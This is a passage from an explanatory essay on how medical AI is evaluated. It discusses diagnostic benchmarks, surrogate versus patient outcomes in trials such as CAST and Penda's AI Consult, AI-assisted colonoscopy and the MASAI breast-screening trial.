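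*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, reported that the orchestrator was right in up to 85% of cases and reached correct diagnoses more cost-effectively than physicians. Both statements fit the results, but the version that reached 85.5% spent 2.4 times as much per patient as the doctors did and was cheaper only per correct diagnosis. Readers could easily conclude from the announcement that the system achieved this accuracy while spending less on each patient.

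By the table's figures, the most accurate version would correctly diagnose 56 more patients in every 1,000 than the budget version and spend an additional $4.8 million, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be a good use of money if the disease is deadly and curable, but it is mostly waste if doctors would give the same treatment anyway.

These costs include only what is spent before the doctor or model gives a diagnosis. In practice, a patient with a wrong diagnosis may have months of useless treatment and then more tests. Counting those costs would probably favour the orchestrator, because it was wrong much less often.

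Price is also a poor guide to what a test is like for the patient. A lumbar puncture can cost less than an MRI scan, but it involves a needle in the spine. Nori and colleagues accept that a practical system would have to consider discomfort, risk and delays as well as money.

### Healthy patients and ordinary illnesses

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had only a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the orchestrator would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one. A system that diagnosed a serious illness in every healthy person could still have scored 85.5%.

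The choice of cases may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage. Suppose a set of symptoms fits a common disease and a rare one equally well, but the common disease affects 50 times as many people. A doctor who always diagnoses the common disease will be right for 50 of every 51 such patients. Journal editors looking for instructive cases are much more likely to publish the one exception. Doctors learn from years of practice to expect common diseases, and this good habit can lower their scores on a test based on journal cases.

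Later evidence shows that models' advantage over doctors extends beyond medical curiosities. The *Science* study also included scenarios from a large database of emergency-room admissions, and Reuters reports that the system outperformed physicians on those too. In Brodeur and colleagues' comparison on randomly selected emergency patients, a different model also beat the physicians. But its 12-point lead was about a quarter of the orchestrator's lead on complex cases. The two studies used different models and doctors, so the choice of cases may explain only part of the difference.

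### Patients who answer every question

The Gatekeeper is easier to get information from than a real patient, because it answers in clinical language and has the whole case file. Real patients forget when their symptoms began, describe pain in ways that mislead doctors and leave out things that embarrass them. The orchestrator solved the hand-sanitiser case cheaply because the simulated patient reported drinking the sanitiser. A real patient might have denied it, and the system would then have had to order tests or detect the lie.

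The simulation can also make tests look more useful than they are. Because the Gatekeeper generates missing results to fit the case, a doctor or model that orders an unusual test gets a result consistent with the true disease. Ordering many tests may therefore work better in the simulation than in a hospital, where each additional test is another chance of a result that points to the wrong disease.

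Doctors also have less information in a text-based test than they do at the bedside. A doctor who can tell from across the room that a patient is struggling to breathe cannot use that skill in a chat window. The models' lead in text may therefore shrink at the bedside, or it may remain if a nurse can record the same signs for the model.

In both the orchestrator study and the emergency-room comparison, the model worked alone, so neither result shows how well doctors would do with its help. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 40%, and the model gets right every case that the doctor does. The pair will be right in 80% of cases if the doctor always accepts the model's answer, but in only 40%, the same as the doctor alone, if the doctor accepts it only when it matches their own first guess.

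Microsoft's researchers next plan to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the system can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to Reuters. Triage means deciding which patients doctors should see first, so the accuracy of the final diagnosis would be a poor measure of it. A nurse who suspects sepsis does the job well by sending the patient straight to a doctor before anyone has identified the infection, and a system that needs seven tests to identify it correctly may take too long.

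## Randomised trials: intermediate outcomes and patient outcomes

A simulated case ends when the doctor or model names a disease. A randomised trial can follow real patients until they recover or die, but many trials measure only an intermediate outcome, such as a steadier heartbeat or a better treatment plan, and researchers assume that better health will follow. A heart-drug trial in the 1980s showed that one such assumption was wrong.

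### The heart-rhythm trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra, irregular heartbeats. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye describe the trial of that name, which tested whether suppressing these beats would prevent deaths from arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

The trial's design favoured the drugs, because it compared only patients who had already done well on the intermediate outcome. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that worked. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the requirement as 80–90% suppression of the irregular beats. Researchers then randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to the patients who had responded.

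Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record. In April 1989 the researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths |
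|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) |

About one additional patient died for every 21 who took the drugs. The difference is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Arrhythmia caused two-thirds of the deaths, and it killed more patients on the drugs than on placebo, although doctors were giving the drugs to prevent such deaths. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so counting those would not have revealed the harm either.

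The researchers continued to test the third drug, moricizine, but changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this part of the trial early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

This was an example of the surrogate paradox. If the researchers had recorded only heart rhythm, they would have reported a success because heart rhythm did improve, and random assignment would not have exposed the harm.

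### Fewer errors in the notes

Two studies of AI Consult show how the choice between intermediate and patient outcomes affects research on AI. The tool checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer with about three years of training instead of a doctor. As the officer types, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

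*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

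These are process outcomes, and the physicians could judge them only from the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer may get a lower rating than one who does both, even if the patient receives the same care. Some of the improvement in ratings may therefore have come from fuller notes rather than better care.

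The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since a language model had also helped to shape the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

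Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. The study's figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, so most of these errors evidently didn't stop patients from feeling better within about a week.

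Measures based on what patients say or do can also mislead. Korom and colleagues checked how many patients went elsewhere for more care. The figure was 7.9% if a physician had judged their medication inappropriate, compared with 12.3% if all of it was appropriate. Some patients may have wanted drugs they didn't need and gone elsewhere when they didn't get them. If so, a tool that prevented needless prescriptions could score worse on this measure.

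### The trial of treatment failure

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health the primary outcome. This cluster randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

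The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged whether treatment had failed.

Agweyu and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome with the tool divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

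| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better-rated notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Better-rated treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The tool clearly improved the ratings, but the trial did not show that it reduced treatment failure.

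### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio from these figures is 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the two percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in failures. Both explained that the difference was not statistically significant.

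The likely cause is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. With only about six officers per clinic, random assignment could easily give one clinic mostly officers with the tool and another mostly officers without it. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

If failures are more common at some clinics than others, this can reverse the overall result. The figures below are invented:

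| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Patients in both clinics do better with the tool, but the tool looks worse in the combined total because most of its patients go to the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the fairer comparison. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the adjusted result depends on a statistical model and on only 196 failures, and its interval includes 1.

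### Alerts that clinicians did not follow

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them clearly so. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The physicians considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. At least 521 of these were departures from the advice, because officers fully followed it in only 195 cases.

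During the 2025 study, Penda coached clinicians in using the tool and told them how they ranked against colleagues in responding to red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. In the month before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their trial measured the tool's effect in ordinary use, not the effect its advice could have if officers followed it.

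Researchers can't settle that second question just by comparing patients whose clinicians used a tool with similar patients whose clinicians didn't. A trial of an AI stethoscope, discussed on the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), shows why. Doctors seldom used the device, but patients they examined with it were 2.3 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as apparently similar patients in the other group. The difference may be a real benefit, but it may also arise because doctors chose to examine patients they were already worried about, which random assignment doesn't rule out in this comparison.

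One result in the AI Consult trial was unfavourable to the tool. Officers using it classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for the other officers (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, because the trial tested nine outcomes of this kind, covering prescriptions, high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition, without correcting for the number of tests. If the tool had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one result this extreme would occur about 19% of the time. Few patients would have noticed the difference during the trial, because officers tested only 5–6% of those they classified as at risk.

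### No benefit, a small benefit or a late one

The tool may have improved the notes without improving patients' care. Officers with the tool were no better at choosing when to prescribe antibiotics for fever, and they did not diagnose significantly more high blood pressure or malnutrition. These outcomes depend less on how well an officer writes notes. But some of the groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in the antibiotics comparison. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, which suggests that care itself did change in one way. Agweyu and colleagues had not planned the spending analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the primary outcome.

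The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It started in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended. During that study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If some of these clinicians were randomly assigned to the group without the tool in the new trial, they would still have known what they had learned.

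The trial may also have missed a small benefit, because it had little chance of detecting one. Agweyu and colleagues recruited enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study gives little reason to expect an effect that large. Suppose that treatment errors caused every failure, and that the tool prevented 13% of errors, dangerous and harmless alike. Failures would then fall by 13%, from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Under the trial's planning assumptions, a study would need roughly 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000, according to Michigan Public.

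The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, about twice the maximum from this calculation. Either the tool was especially good at catching dangerous errors or part of the estimate was due to chance. If the estimate is right and applies to all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year. That benefit would be well worth 4 cents a patient, even if it is too small for a trial of nearly 10,000 people to detect.

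Fourteen days may also be too short to show a missed diagnosis. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate, and Njeri then heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up and nobody had noticed the defect within two weeks, his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

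Longer follow-up would capture cases like this but probably would not reveal a large benefit from treating common long-term illnesses. For high blood pressure, diagnosis and treatment would have to improve first, and in the trial neither did. Officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, and started treatment for 23 and 36 of these patients respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

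The trial rules out the halving of failures that it was designed to detect, since that would be an odds ratio of about 0.5 and the interval starts at 0.55. It can't distinguish a small benefit from none, and it isn't evidence of harm. The heart-rhythm trial found many more deaths with the drugs than chance could explain, whereas the AI Consult results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

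The trial did not establish that the tool is safe either, although Agweyu and colleagues say in the abstract that it did. The trial had no non-inferiority margin, and only 31 patients in the analysis died or went to hospital. The interval for that outcome ranges from 70% lower odds with the tool to nearly twice the odds. In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference in rare harms does not mean that the two groups were equally safe.

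### How often AI trials measure patients' health

Trials of medical AI usually succeed on the outcomes they measure. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classified 40 as positive and one as negative, based mainly on each trial's primary outcome. But they counted diagnostic accuracy and sticking to a treatment as clinical outcomes, along with symptoms and death, so their review does not show that 40 AI tools made patients healthier.

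*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar success rate in trials on the heart and circulation. Of 31 trials, 22 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Only three used what the review calls a hard clinical endpoint (death, the return of a disease, or a new vascular event such as a stroke). Some of the others measured outcomes patients may also care about, such as quality of life, but most of the benefits were in intermediate outcomes such as faster procedures or more diagnoses.

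All three trials with hard endpoints found a benefit. In the largest, which included 21,603 stroke patients in China, an AI decision-support system reduced the rate of new vascular events over three months by 26%. These results are encouraging, but researchers may choose such demanding endpoints mainly for tools they already have good reason to trust, so other tools might not succeed as often.

The evidence from primary care is weaker. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten AI studies published by the end of 2025, before the AI Consult trial. Only two measured patient-important outcomes, and neither showed a benefit. One, on childhood asthma, had just 184 patients. In the other, physiotherapists used a system that based its suggestions on similar past patients. Daily functioning improved by a worthwhile amount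 in 59.7% of patients with the system and 70.3% without it.

That could be a real harm, but the same trial found almost no difference in how patients rated their overall recovery. The physiotherapists also used the system little, and mainly to support what they already did, so it is hard to see how it could have caused such a large loss.

The best evidence that AI tools can save lives comes from hospitals. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of tools in live use or in tests with doctors. Four reported lower mortality:

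| Tool | Comparison | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Warning based on a heart tracing, Taiwan | Random assignment of 15,965 patients | 3.6% against 4.3% within 90 days |
| Hourly risk score checked by nurses, 19 US hospitals | Hospitals that had the tool and those still waiting for it | 3.0 fewer per 1,000 eligible patients |
| Sepsis alert, five US hospitals | Alerts that staff confirmed within three hours and those they did not | 3.3 percentage points lower |
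| Sepsis alert, two US emergency departments | Before and after the tool arrived | 1.9 percentage points lower |

The Taiwanese trial is the strongest of these because it assigned patients at random and made death its primary outcome. Its model analysed electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. The death rate was 17% lower with the alerts, a result that was only just statistically significant (confidence interval 1% to 30%). Taj and colleagues caution that the benefit was concentrated in high-risk patients, but this is also what one would expect if the alerts worked, since those were the patients doctors were alerted to.

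This trial was also more likely than the AI Consult trial to detect an effect. About 630 of its patients died, compared with 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial, and hospital doctors could do more for a patient in danger than a clinical officer could for someone with a cold.

The findings of the three US studies are less certain because none assigned patients at random. Hospitals that received the risk score first may have been better equipped, and other improvements in care may have begun at the same time as the emergency-department alert. The five-hospital sepsis study has the same weakness as the comparison of stethoscope users. Staff may confirm an alert quickly because the diagnosis is clear or because they are less busy, and either could improve a patient's chances even if the model had no effect.

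A second Taiwanese trial shows that finding more disease does not establish that patients live longer. Among 13,631 hospital patients, an alert based on electrocardiograms raised the share newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths within 30 days were almost the same, at 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it. Heart treatment may take longer than 30 days to save a life, so the additional diagnoses may still have been useful. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because its researchers had changed the primary outcome's definition and the length of follow-up after registering the protocol.

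## Randomised trials of cancer screening: detection and disease

Cancer screening programmes examine large numbers of people who feel well, and finding more disease can harm some of them. Early treatment of a dangerous cancer may save a life. But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause illness, and a patient with one may go through surgery and years of worry for nothing. Doctors call the detection of such a tumour overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm, where further tests show no cancer. An overdiagnosed cancer is real, so it counts as a success when screening is judged by how many cancers it detects.

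Doctors usually can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed, but researchers can estimate the number by following groups over time. Suppose AI helps radiologists find 10 more cancers among 10,000 women. Nobody can tell on the day of the screening whether those cancers would have caused illness. If all 10 would have, these women should have 10 fewer cancers in later years than similar women screened without AI. If none would have, both groups will have the same number of later cancers, and 10 women will have had treatment they didn't need.

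### Why colonoscopy trials count adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, though most never do. AI software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Trials of this software usually measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma that a pathologist confirms. The measure became standard because it predicts later cancer. Research cited in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer after colonoscopy. Professional societies now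 expect endoscopists to reach an ADR of at least 35% in the United States and 25% in Europe.

ADR is also much easier to measure than cancer. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. A trial would need to follow roughly 250,000 patients for years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction. Researchers can measure ADR in a few hundred patients as soon as the pathology results arrive.

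But the link between ADR and cancer comes from comparing endoscopists. An endoscopist with a high ADR probably examines the bowel carefully and so finds more adenomas of every size. Software might raise ADR just by pointing out the smallest ones. Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint would require the same cancer risk at the same ADR, whether the endoscopist reached it by careful examination or with software. Comparisons between endoscopists can't establish that.

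ADR also counts each patient only once. An endoscopist who removes one tiny adenoma and misses a large one gets the same credit as one who removes both.

### Which adenomas the software finds

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' performance, describes an early trial of 685 patients in which AI raised ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Later trials have generally found smaller effects. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best evidence raised ADR by a relative 15% to 26%, so an endoscopist with an ADR of 40% would reach between 46% and 50%. Some trials found no gain. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced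 endoscopists had an ADR of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it.

Advanced adenomas matter most. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026), in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, define these as adenomas that are at least 10 mm across or have certain worrying features under the microscope. They describe AI's gains in detecting advanced adenomas as small or inconsistent, and note that endoscopists who use AI may also remove more harmless tissue.

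In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) combined five trials with 3,158 patients. With AI, 17% more patients had an adenoma detected, but the detection rate for advanced adenomas was almost unchanged (ratio 0.97, interval 0.73 to 1.29). The interval is wide because advanced adenomas are uncommon, and it is consistent with anything from a 27% fall in their detection rate to a 29% rise.

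Hsu and colleagues tested AI at four Taiwanese centres that already had high detection rates. The trial, published in April 2026, analysed 1,356 patients, most of whom had a colonoscopy because a test had found blood in their stool.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma (ADR) | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Adenomas per patient | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Adenomas of 5 mm or less per patient | 0.91 | 0.75 |
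| Advanced adenomas per patient | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Rate of removing non-neoplastic (harmless) polyps | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Patients advised to return in 3 to 5 years | 10.4% | 7.2% |

About three-quarters of the additional adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. The differences in advanced adenomas and in harmless polyps could both easily have been due to chance, so this trial does not support the worry about needless removals. The 5.2-point difference in ADR fell just short of statistical superiority (interval −0.1 to 10.5). The trial did establish non-inferiority, but the margin was 10 points, so the software could have passed even if it had somewhat lowered detection.

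If a gain in ADR from AI protected patients as much as an equal difference in ADR between endoscopists does, a gain of 5.2 percentage points would mean about 15% fewer later cancers. If protection comes mainly from removing advanced adenomas, the benefit could be close to zero. Hsu and colleagues also cite a study of a similar screening programme in which cancer risk did not differ significantly among the three groups of endoscopists with the highest ADRs. Centres that already find adenomas in more than half their patients may therefore have little to gain.

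A clearer drawback is that removing additional tiny adenomas can bring patients back sooner, because guidelines base follow-up partly on how many adenomas a patient has had. In the trial, about 32 more patients in every 1,000 were advised to return in three to five years with AI than without it. On the other hand, less experienced endoscopists gained more from the software. Their ADR was 58.0% with it and 47.9% without it, although Hsu and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory.

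### How guideline panels weighed the evidence

In 2025 two expert panels used the same systematic review to assess computer-aided detection software for colonoscopy. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against the software, while a panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* advised against routine use, according to The Hospitalist (2025). The *BMJ* panel's recommendation was weak, so the two positions were similar. The AGA panel found only very low-certainty evidence on several critical long-term outcomes. It also used a computer simulation of the software's effects, as Sultan (2025) explains in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*.

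The panels had to weigh an uncertain reduction in cancer against a likely increase in colonoscopies. If the software prevented five cancers and led to 300 additional follow-up examinations for every 10,000 patients, many patients would accept that exchange, but others would not. If it prevented no cancers, nobody should accept the additional examinations. Trials that measure ADR can't show which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

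Shahnaz Sultan, a co-author of the AGA guideline, said that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that doctors need a version that finds the difficult ones, Patient Care Online (2025) reported. In its summary of the guideline, the AGA asks researchers to focus on cancers after colonoscopy and not just on polyps, and calls for a review of follow-up intervals. Changing the intervals could remove much of the burden, because fewer people would come back early if follow-up guidelines did not count one or two additional tiny adenomas.

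### Do endoscopists lose skill?

If endoscopists come to depend on AI, a trial that compares colonoscopies with and without it can exaggerate its benefit. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using the software. A year later, the rate is still 28% with the software on but has dropped to 22% with it off. A trial run then would measure a gain of 6 percentage points from the software, although patients are no better off than before.

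In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported a drop of this size. After their centres introduced AI, experienced endoscopists' ADR in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing. Another study found that endoscopists' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, which may explain the drop.

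A prospective trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
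| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it, including with larger polyps, which matter more. Experienced endoscopists did not benefit. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using the software than before they started.

Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured colonoscopies without AI during a period when the endoscopists were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues took the software away before measuring, and they suggest that a loss of skill may fade once endoscopists have to work without AI. The studies also counted different things, so an endoscopist who had stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would have a lower ADR but the same score in the Norwegian study.

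The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss either. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval is consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The phases also ran in a fixed order, so the inexperienced group had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

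The Taiwanese trial provides some further evidence against endoscopists losing skill while they use AI. The same endoscopists worked with and without AI for almost three years, and their ADR without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. However, the analysed data included only 675 AI-assisted colonoscopies across all the endoscopists, which may be too few for anyone to become dependent on it.

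### The MASAI trial: less reading and more cancers

Breast screening provides a better test of whether detection leads to less disease, because a large Swedish trial also counted the cancers that appeared later. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

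The researchers published the results in three stages, starting with the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. At 50 mammograms an hour, that would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. The main worry was that single readers would miss cancers, so the researchers had planned to consider stopping the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the standard group.

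Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, then reported detection for all the women. The figures for later cancers in the table below come from the third report.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
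| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists smaller gains of 4% and 14% from two other prospective studies. Those studies used AI in different ways, and the review advises against averaging the three results.

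Some of the 76 additional cancers may be overdiagnoses. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Overdiagnosis is most likely with low-grade in situ cancers, and older detection software had raised concerns because it found more in situ cancers without finding more invasive ones. In MASAI, each group had three ductal in situ cancers of the lowest grade, and more than half of the additional ductal in situ cancers were the highest grade. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group.

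The evidence on invasive cancers is less reassuring. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, argues that the results suggest a genuine benefit and not overdiagnosis. The results do make it unlikely that all the additional cancers were harmless, but we can't tell from their type and grade how many were.

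### Cancers that appeared between screenings

MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Their rate is also a more demanding test of AI than the detection rate, because finding many slow-growing cancers would raise detection without preventing interval cancers.

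Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening non-inferior if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval corresponds to 18% more, so the result establishes non-inferiority.

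It does not establish a reduction. The groups differed by only 11 cancers, and if AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but this difference is only about 1.6 standard errors.

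Non-inferiority is still a valuable result because most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the detection figures alone could not show whether this was safe. If radiologists had found 100 more slow-growing cancers but missed 24 more fast-growing ones, the trial would still have reported 76 more cancers, and the missed ones would have appeared between screenings. The actual results make a large increase in such cancers unlikely, which supports the earlier finding that AI can safely reduce radiologists' work.

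Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. Every overdiagnosed cancer counts as one that screening found. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

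A model can also improve at detection without getting better at finding the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

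Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) adds that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness. The trial also used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely too much on AI once they believe it is safe.

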